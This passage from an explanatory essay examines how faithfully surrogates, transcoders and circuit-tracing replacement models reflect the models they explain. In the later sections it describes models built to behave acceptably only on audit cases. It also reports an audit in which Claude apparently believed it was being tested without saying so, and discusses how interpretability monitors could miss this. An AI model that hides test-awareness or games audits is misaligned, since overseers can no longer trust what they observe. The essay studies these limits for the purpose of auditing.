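3. They put the reduced keys and queries back into the model and compared its predictions with the original's.

The simplified model, reduced to four dimensions, matched nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. On strings with deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time, and a simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have underestimated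 how well the original handles new cases.

Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. The researchers kept the keys and queries but gave all the attention to the single best match instead of spreading it over several positions. This version matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original at greater depths, so agreement on one kind of unfamiliar case did not guarantee agreement on another.

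According to the researchers, the strongest directions capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That was enough for familiar strings, but on new ones the simplified model tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. Choosing the directions from a wider range of strings might help, but a feature that matters only in rare cases may vary so little that the simplification drops it anyway.

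They then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention head (a unit that matches its own keys and queries) at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. But agreement was not discernibly lower on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

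Friedman and colleagues think gaps are larger on "algorithmic" tasks, where the model must use one particular feature precisely, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the code. The gaps were smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy earlier words, cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. By analogy, a surrogate for a risk score may extrapolate better if the score adds up many ordinary risk factors than if it contains an exact rule about a rare combination of offences. The experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time, so they do not show how large the gaps would be in a commercial system.

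### Models that part on new cases

Even two full models can agree almost perfectly on a test and still disagree on cases outside it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets.

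All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so any two of them agreed on at least 98%. Since half the strings were valid, the correlation between their yes-or-no answers was at least about 0.96. But a string such as "))((" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model that counts brackets will accept it, while one that checks nesting will reject it, so the two would disagree on every item in a test made up of such strings.

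Some of the simplest models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have got half of the invalid ones wrong. A surrogate fitted to familiar strings could therefore have matched such a model perfectly on those strings without containing the rule.

Looking inside the models helped, since those whose attention tracked nesting errors in familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. Disabling the attention patterns to test their role was less reliable. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed it substantially on new ones, and the two effects correlated at just 0.24. An auditor who tests a model's internal parts only on familiar cases can therefore be misled about new ones too.

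Refitting may repair a surrogate that fails because its builder fitted it to the wrong cases. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, using tools that rebuild a language model's internal activity from a large dictionary of simpler features. In a small test network, the rebuilding error grew steadily as they moved the inputs away from the training data. They then realigned the dictionaries of two language models using about 2,000 samples of activity on new text. The realignment took under three seconds and needed no labelled data.

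On prompts designed to make models state falsehoods, replacing part of GPT-2's activity with the rebuilt version changed its prediction loss by 0.047 before the realignment and by 0.001 after it. The improvement was much smaller for the larger Pythia-1.4B, where the change fell from 0.035 to 0.028. The method also requires a sample of the new cases, which an auditor may not have until the model is in use.

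Agreement on new cases can sometimes be predicted from agreement on familiar ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of image classifiers on familiar and changed images, such as photographs with artificial fog. In six of eight changes, a pair's agreement on the familiar images closely predicted its agreement on the new ones, with an R² of 0.97 or more. R² was only 0.23 for images of cancer tissue and 0.42 for photographs from wildlife cameras. A researcher needs many pairs of models to find such a pattern. The county has only one pair, and one of its two models is a short formula, so the analyst can't assume that their agreement will follow the same pattern.

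### Fidelity for different groups

A test can also hide poor agreement for some of the people it did include. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how closely surrogates matched opaque models, separately for groups defined by sex or race. They trained two opaque models, a neural network and a logistic regression, on each of four datasets. They explained each model in four ways: with LIME, SHAP, an additive model like Tan and colleagues' mimic, and a small decision tree.

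The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the opaque model was a neural network. Fidelity here is measured by how often the two models' labels match.

| Outcome predicted | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
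| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large for the bar exam and small for reoffending, so a large gap is worth checking for but can't be assumed. For the logistic regressions, which are simpler to copy, no gap exceeded 3.7 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because its values always add up to the opaque model's output, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs.

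The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but for the sex with lower fidelity it was only 6.9 points below the average. For both figures to be correct, that sex must have made up about two-thirds of the sample.

Whether agreement holds across groups also depends on how it is measured. For deaths in intensive care, a decision tree copied a logistic regression's labels about equally well for men and women, with a gap of 1.2 points. The gap was 8.1 points when the researchers used AUROC, which here is the chance that the tree ranks a patient the regression predicts will die above one it predicts will live. The second figure would matter more to a hospital that used the tree to rank patients.

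Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Retraining LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks in three datasets, but not in the reoffending data.
- Giving the decision trees equal numbers from each group did not help consistently, and in one case it made the gap much wider.
- Making the opaque model itself treat racial groups more equally cut the tree's gap in the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8. Measured by AUROC, though, the gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

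They advise people who use surrogates to report fidelity for each group, since no single remedy worked everywhere.

Unequal fidelity matters most when an auditor uses the surrogate to look for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple relation. Take the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, first under the surrogate and then under the opaque model. The surrogate misstates this difference by exactly

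(average error in group 1) − (average error in group 2)

where the error is the surrogate's output minus the opaque model's. If the surrogate errs equally in both groups, it shows the disparity correctly even if its fidelity is modest. If it errs mainly in favour of one group, it can make the disparity vanish.

### A tree that hid discrimination

*Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) describes an imaginary bank whose secret rule approves elves who earn more than 10 coins and rejects everyone else, including all ogres. A regulator runs the rule on ten creatures and trains a decision tree to copy the answers. Three of the six elves and two of the four ogres earn more than 10 coins.

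The tree-building program starts with the question that best separates the creatures into approvals and refusals. It measures the impurity of each group on a scale from 0, where everyone got the same decision, to 0.5, where approvals and refusals are evenly mixed. Splitting by salary leaves an average impurity of 0.24, and splitting by species leaves 0.30. Salary therefore comes first and species second, although both conditions are equally necessary for a loan.

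A regulator who wants a short, readable tree might keep only the first question. The shortened tree approves everyone who earns more than 10 coins, because most of them got loans.

| | Elves approved | Ogres approved |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's rule | 50% | 0% |
| Full tree | 50% | 0% |
| Tree with only the first question | 50% | 50% |

The shortened tree agrees with the bank in eight cases out of ten, but its fidelity is 100% for elves and 50% for ogres. Both errors involve ogres whom the bank refused, so the discrimination does not appear in the explanation.

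Wilhelm and Zweig had expected a surrogate tree to show such blatant discrimination near the top, but they prove that the order of the tree's questions depends on the make-up of the sample when the inputs are unrelated. A bank that chooses the sample can therefore influence how important species looks.

They also consider a less extreme bank, which approves every creature with a high salary, none with a low salary, and only elves with a medium salary. Suppose there are as many elves as ogres, half of each have medium salaries, and the rest are split evenly between high and low. The bank then refuses half of all ogres purely because of their species, yet the tree still splits on salary first.

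The regulator could find the discrimination in both examples without a surrogate, by comparing approval rates. The first bank approves 50% of elves and no ogres, and the second approves 75% of elves and 25% of ogres. With real applicants, a difference in rates might partly reflect differences in income, so the regulator would also have to compare people with similar incomes. The examples are much simpler than real lending, and the full tree contains the question about species, but the examples show that it is dangerous to shorten a tree or to treat a question's position as a measure of its importance.

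### Models built to look harmless

The imaginary bank applied the same rule to every applicant. An owner who can predict or choose the audit's cases could instead deceive the auditor by making the model follow an acceptable rule on those cases and a different one on real applicants. The surrogate would not reveal the second rule, because it reflects only the cases on which its builder ran the opaque model. The models that researchers designed to hide their main input from LIME and SHAP show that this deception can work. Higher fidelity on the audit's cases would not prevent it, because the surrogate would only copy the acceptable rule more accurately.

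Auditors can make this harder by drawing cases from the model's real workload, without letting the owner select them, and comparing the answers with the model's past decisions. Even then, past decisions alone may not be enough. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that establishing from observed data that explanations are fair requires assumptions about cause and effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, is similarly cautious about simplified copies of language models, pointing out that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the copy have learned only that they did not find one there.

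### Stating where a surrogate holds

A defender of surrogates can reply that no test covers every case. The vendor has tested the secret model on only some defendants, and a county that demanded proof for all possible defendants could not use any model. A surrogate could be sound within a limited range, as the ideal gas law is, provided its builder states that range.

This reply is right, but it requires the builder to name the population the claim covers, for example everyone booked into the county's jail between 2023 and 2025, and to say whom the sample left out. "The surrogate matches the secret model at 0.95" omits both. A surrogate tested only on defendants whom the court released may not match the secret model's scores for those the court detained.

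The statement also needs the range of the inputs, including their combinations. The sample may contain people aged 18 to 70 and people with up to 15 convictions but nobody under 25 with more than six, and the surrogate's output for such a person would be a guess. If the builder can run the secret model, a suitable check from DFKI's catalogue is to change each case slightly and see whether the two models agree as often as before. A sharp drop suggests that the surrogate fits little beyond the sample. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI models, recommends a harder test, in which the explanation has to predict behaviour on new cases where likely shortcuts fail. The builder could use young defendants with long records, for whom age and experience don't go together.

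The fidelity figures for each group come next, with the number of people each is based on. If the surrogate gives the same label as the secret model for 95% of a group of 2,000, the true figure is probably within one percentage point of that. With only 50 people, it could easily be six points lower.

Finally, the builder should say how the county will check the surrogate once it is in use. Measuring agreement requires no outcomes, as Baek and colleagues stress, so the county doesn't have to wait two years to see who reoffends. It can run both models on each month's defendants and count the matches. If the surrogate agreed with the secret model 95% of the time in the test, chance variation would usually leave the figure for a month with 400 defendants between 93% and 97%. A fall to 88% would mean that the defendants or one of the models had changed, and the defence lawyer should stop relying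 on the surrogate until the analyst finds out which.

The county can do this check only while it can still run the secret model. If it cancels the contract and switches to the analyst's formula, it will instead have to compare the formula's forecasts with what defendants later do. Running both models side by side for some months before cancelling would therefore be sensible.

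## Must a stand-in share the opaque model's internal mechanism?

The county's monthly check compares only the two models' outputs, and the analyst's earlier test compares only how those outputs change when an input changes. A stand-in could pass both tests and still calculate its answers differently. Mechanistic faithfulness, the strictest kind of sameness, requires the stand-in to reach each output by the same internal steps as the opaque model.

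Suppose one program adds two numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up the answer in a table of 10,000 stored sums. A second program adds the digits from right to left and carries. They agree on every pair in that range, so their correlation is exactly 1, and a cashier could use either. The difference matters to someone who needs 100 + 5, which is not in the table. It also matters to someone fixing a fault, because a wrong table entry affects only one sum, while a wrong rule for 7 + 8 affects every sum that uses it.

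Testing larger numbers would reveal which program uses the table. But a third program could add 5 to 100 by counting up five steps from 100, and it would agree with the carrying program on every pair of whole numbers. An online essay, *how far can observation take us*, calls a stand-in observationally faithful if it gives the same output as the original for every input in a stated range. The counting program meets that standard for any range, and only its running time or intermediate results reveal that it works differently. Hoffman could not see his judges' intermediate results, but researchers who have a language model's files can read and change every number inside it, so they can test its mechanism more directly.

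### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A language model holds a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each word's list separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

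Researchers therefore often study a more readable stand-in. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from a few active "features". If h is the list of numbers for one word, the autoencoder calculates

features = φ(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂ × features + b₂

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The function φ sets most features to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

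A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it is a surrogate for one part of the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder only describes what a layer's activity contains, whereas a transcoder is meant to show how the layer calculates its output. A transcoder can be readable and accurate on ordinary text but still be wrong about that calculation.

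Researchers score transcoders by their outputs in two ways. One is to measure the fraction of the variance in the MLP's output that the transcoder leaves unexplained (1 − R²). The other is to replace the MLPs with transcoders and compare the resulting model's next-word predictions with the original's. Researchers count how often the two models' most likely words match, or calculate the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

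The stand-in that best reproduces an MLP's output may not be the one that best preserves the model's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built an alternative to the transcoder by keeping only the MLP's most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction. In Gemma 3 4B, this alternative matched the original model's next-word probabilities better than transcoders did, although its error on the MLP's output was much higher. Some of what transcoders reproduce accurately therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

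### Circuit tracing

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a method called circuit tracing that uses a replacement model to find the steps behind a single answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an example in which the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas:

1. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of later layers as well as their own.
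2. They drew a graph of which features had contributed to which. A "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin".
3. They suppressed the Texas feature in Claude itself and put a California feature in its place. Claude answered "Sacramento".

The graph describes the replacement model. The third step, swapping the Texas feature, is the reason to believe that the graph also describes Claude, because Claude itself produced the new answer. If the feature had been an accident of the transcoder's training, swapping it would probably not have produced the capital of California. Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best available standard, though they note that the researchers were still manipulating the transcoder's features. The swap supports the claim that Claude uses something equivalent to "Texas", but it does not show how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas.

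When researchers draw such a graph, they usually correct each transcoder by adding its error on that prompt, and hold the attention fixed. The corrected model then reproduces the original's answer to the prompt, however badly the transcoders have learned the calculation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that correcting one prompt at a time partly defeats the purpose, which is to reproduce the model's general mechanism.

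Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a two-layer network with four yes-or-no inputs. The network outputs yes if exactly one of the first two inputs is yes and exactly one of the last two is yes. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second combines the results. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs for all 16 input combinations without using its second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like the table of sums.

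Training encouraged this shortcut because it penalises active features, and a feature that is already active can write to another layer with little added penalty. The evidence from real language models is only indirect, because nobody knows their true steps. But the small network proves that a stand-in can match every output, including the intermediate layer's, and still misrepresent how the network reaches its answer.

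### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder that covers only one layer has fewer ways to depart from the model's mechanism, because it must reproduce the model's true state after that layer. Olah compares this to two sorting programs that must hold the same data in memory after every step, so they probably use the same algorithm. But his toy example shows that even a single-layer transcoder can use the wrong mechanism.

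The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then set 5% of the training examples to the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p as a whole and outputs p, although the original network processes p like any other list.

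The extra feature reduces the penalty on active features, because recognising p takes one active feature, whereas handling it number by number takes three. Olah found that memorisation required both the repeated example and the penalty, and that its extent depended on the product of the two.

A simple version of such a feature, for the first three numbers, is

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) × (1, 1, 1)

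For p the sum is 3, so the output is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₂ rises to 1.1, the correct output is (1, 1.1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). In the stand-in, the first output depends on the second input, which does not affect it in the original.

Olah's proposed remedy is to match derivatives as well as outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. At p, the two tables are:

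| Output | Original: effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Memorising feature: effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Training can include a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the tables, which is 6 here. Calculating the full tables for a real layer would take an enormous amount of computation. Olah instead nudges the input in random directions and compares how the two outputs change, which on average gives the same penalty, apart from a constant factor. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off.

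A transcoder can partly get around the penalty by using steep features that are barely active, because these change its derivatives while adding little to the sparsity loss. Matching the model's derivatives perfectly may also be the wrong goal. If a model spreads concepts over shared neurons, its derivatives include interference between those concepts, which a clean explanation should leave out. Olah calls the work very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

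Derivative matching still compares outputs, at points very close to the training examples. Two layers that agreed on every input would have identical derivatives even if they computed their outputs differently. Matching derivatives helps because a wrong mechanism that fits the training examples often gives wrong outputs at nearby points. The method extends attribution fidelity to the inside of a model.

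### A 98.7% match

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, relied on a high match rate to interpret a small model. They studied how language models write facts to an external memory, manage them (adding, updating, deleting or keeping entries) and read them back. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 98.7% of cases, or 148 of 150 prompts (50 for each of the three tasks).

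They then disabled the ten features that seemed most important for each task. For managing memories, this changed the probability of the model's chosen word by 0.26 more than disabling random features did. For writing and reading, the difference was about 0.01 or less. Mao and colleagues concluded that small models can route memories before they have detectable machinery for the content. They thought the 98.7% ruled out the possibility that the transcoders were poor at this size.

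The match rate cannot rule that out. Mao and colleagues do not say whether the replacement model in this test included the prompt-by-prompt corrections, which would make close agreement almost automatic. A third of the prompts also called for one of only four words, which even a rough copy might often get right. The original model answered 34% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so it must have some way of reading facts. It may do so through attention, which the method holds fixed, or through MLP calculations that the transcoders misrepresent. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their causal claims depend on how faithful the transcoders are. The disabling experiment is better evidence for the memory-managing features than the match rate.

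### Checking features against known neurons

Researchers do not know the true features of an ordinary language model, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model whose neurons could serve as known features to check against. They trained it on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time, which pushed each neuron to specialise. GPT-4o-mini could describe these neurons well enough to predict correctly 87% of the time whether one would respond to a text, compared with 61% for an ordinary model of equal quality.

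They then trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. The transcoder could therefore, in principle, have copied the layer exactly. For each neuron, they found the feature whose effect on the layer's output was closest in direction to the neuron's, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones).

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
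|---|---|---|
| Normalised error on the layer's output | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Average cosine similarity to the true neurons | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| The same similarity as an angle | 45° | 62° |

Random directions would score about 0.24, because each neuron is matched to the closest of 8,192 candidates. The transcoder did much better than the autoencoder, probably because it has to learn what triggers each neuron as well as what the neuron adds to the output.

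But an error of 1% corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.99 and a correlation of about 0.995, and the transcoder reached it with features that were typically 45 degrees away from the real ones. The average may hide a mix of neurons that it copied almost perfectly and others that it missed. Either way, near-perfect agreement on outputs did not show that the transcoder had found the layer's real features.

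### Neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a similar correspondence in ordinary models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They examined 13 published transcoders and counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both its trigger and its effect closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features typically accounted for about half of all feature activity, and in some models for much more, so the transcoders partly duplicated the neurons they were supposed to replace.

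These features also accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the derivatives of one Gemma transcoder matched the MLP's at about 0.3. The neuron features alone matched equally well, and all the others together reached only about 0.05. When the researchers retrained transcoders from different random starting points, neuron features usually made up most of the features that reappeared. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when positive and negative activity are counted separately.

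In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so at least these features correspond to something the model uses.

The remaining features may still have some value. Some detected particular two-word phrases that hardly any single neuron picked out, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the models really represent these phrases. Given Olah's point about interference, a score of 0.3 may also understate how faithful a transcoder is. The comparison of derivatives covers only small changes, and the researchers did not compare the two kinds of feature under larger interventions.

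Cammarata, of the research company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can often do without a stand-in. Cammarata attributes the tangled appearance of early image models to design problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to one such model's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, researchers can study the original and need not ask whether a copy is faithful. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support it only partly. They found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but less so at lower activity levels.

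### Changing one word

A stand-in's explanation can also change when the meaning of the text does not. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the most active features for one sentence concerned growing a pathogen, which would lead a safety auditor to block the request. After a small change in wording, the most active features concerned workplace culture, and the auditor would allow the request.

They tested autoencoders and transcoders from five families of models. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 most active features stayed the same on average across layers, depending on the model and the stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 did. These changes may come from the original model's sensitivity to wording rather than from a flaw in the stand-ins. In one experiment, GPT-2's next-word prediction changed after 21%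 of the one-word swaps, and a faithful stand-in should reflect such changes.

To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff used software to prove an upper limit on the gap between a layer and its stand-in. The limit holds for every point in a region around the original sentence, including untested ones. Retraining an autoencoder for GPT-2 to account for this limit lowered the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording, which Ladner and Althoff attribute mainly to GPT-2's own fragility. The guarantee covers only the stand-in's outputs, so a stand-in that produced the same outputs through a different calculation would also satisfy it.

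### When a correct response is enough

Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can reasonably question whether the stand-in's steps matter if it responds correctly to interventions. Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on the level of detail. Two calculators with different chips can carry digits in the same way, so their methods are the same to a student learning arithmetic but not to an engineer repairing one. Olah likewise thinks faithfulness is probably a matter of degree. A stand-in needs to match the original at the steps its user wants to inspect or change, and the Dallas experiment tested one such step.

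A monitoring tool may need less than that. Mao and colleagues used their features to identify which stage had failed when a larger model, Qwen-3 8B, gave a wrong answer. The method identified the correct stage in 76.2% of 193 failures, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full record, a difference of about six cases. The stage labels came from the system's records and a language-model judge, so the researchers could measure the tool's accuracy without determining whether the transcoders were faithful.

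Anthropic has made similar use of natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model is trained to describe an internal state in English, and another is trained to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does.

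The descriptions were still useful when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6. They suggested that early versions were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The researchers could confirm the fault in the data itself, so the descriptions only had to show them where to look.

The risk is greater when nobody can check the result independently. The same audit found signs that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Changing the relevant internal state, or making the prompts more realistic, changed those signs as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have passed the same checks. A monitor based on that state could work well on today's tests but fail to detect when a model recognised a realistic test.

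Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to partial tools, after years of mainly trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that do this. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

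Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their answers and notes may reveal less. Anthropic also increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved. An investigator can often do this by establishing one causal step, as in the Dallas experiment, without explaining the whole network. But the team does not consider its text-based tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
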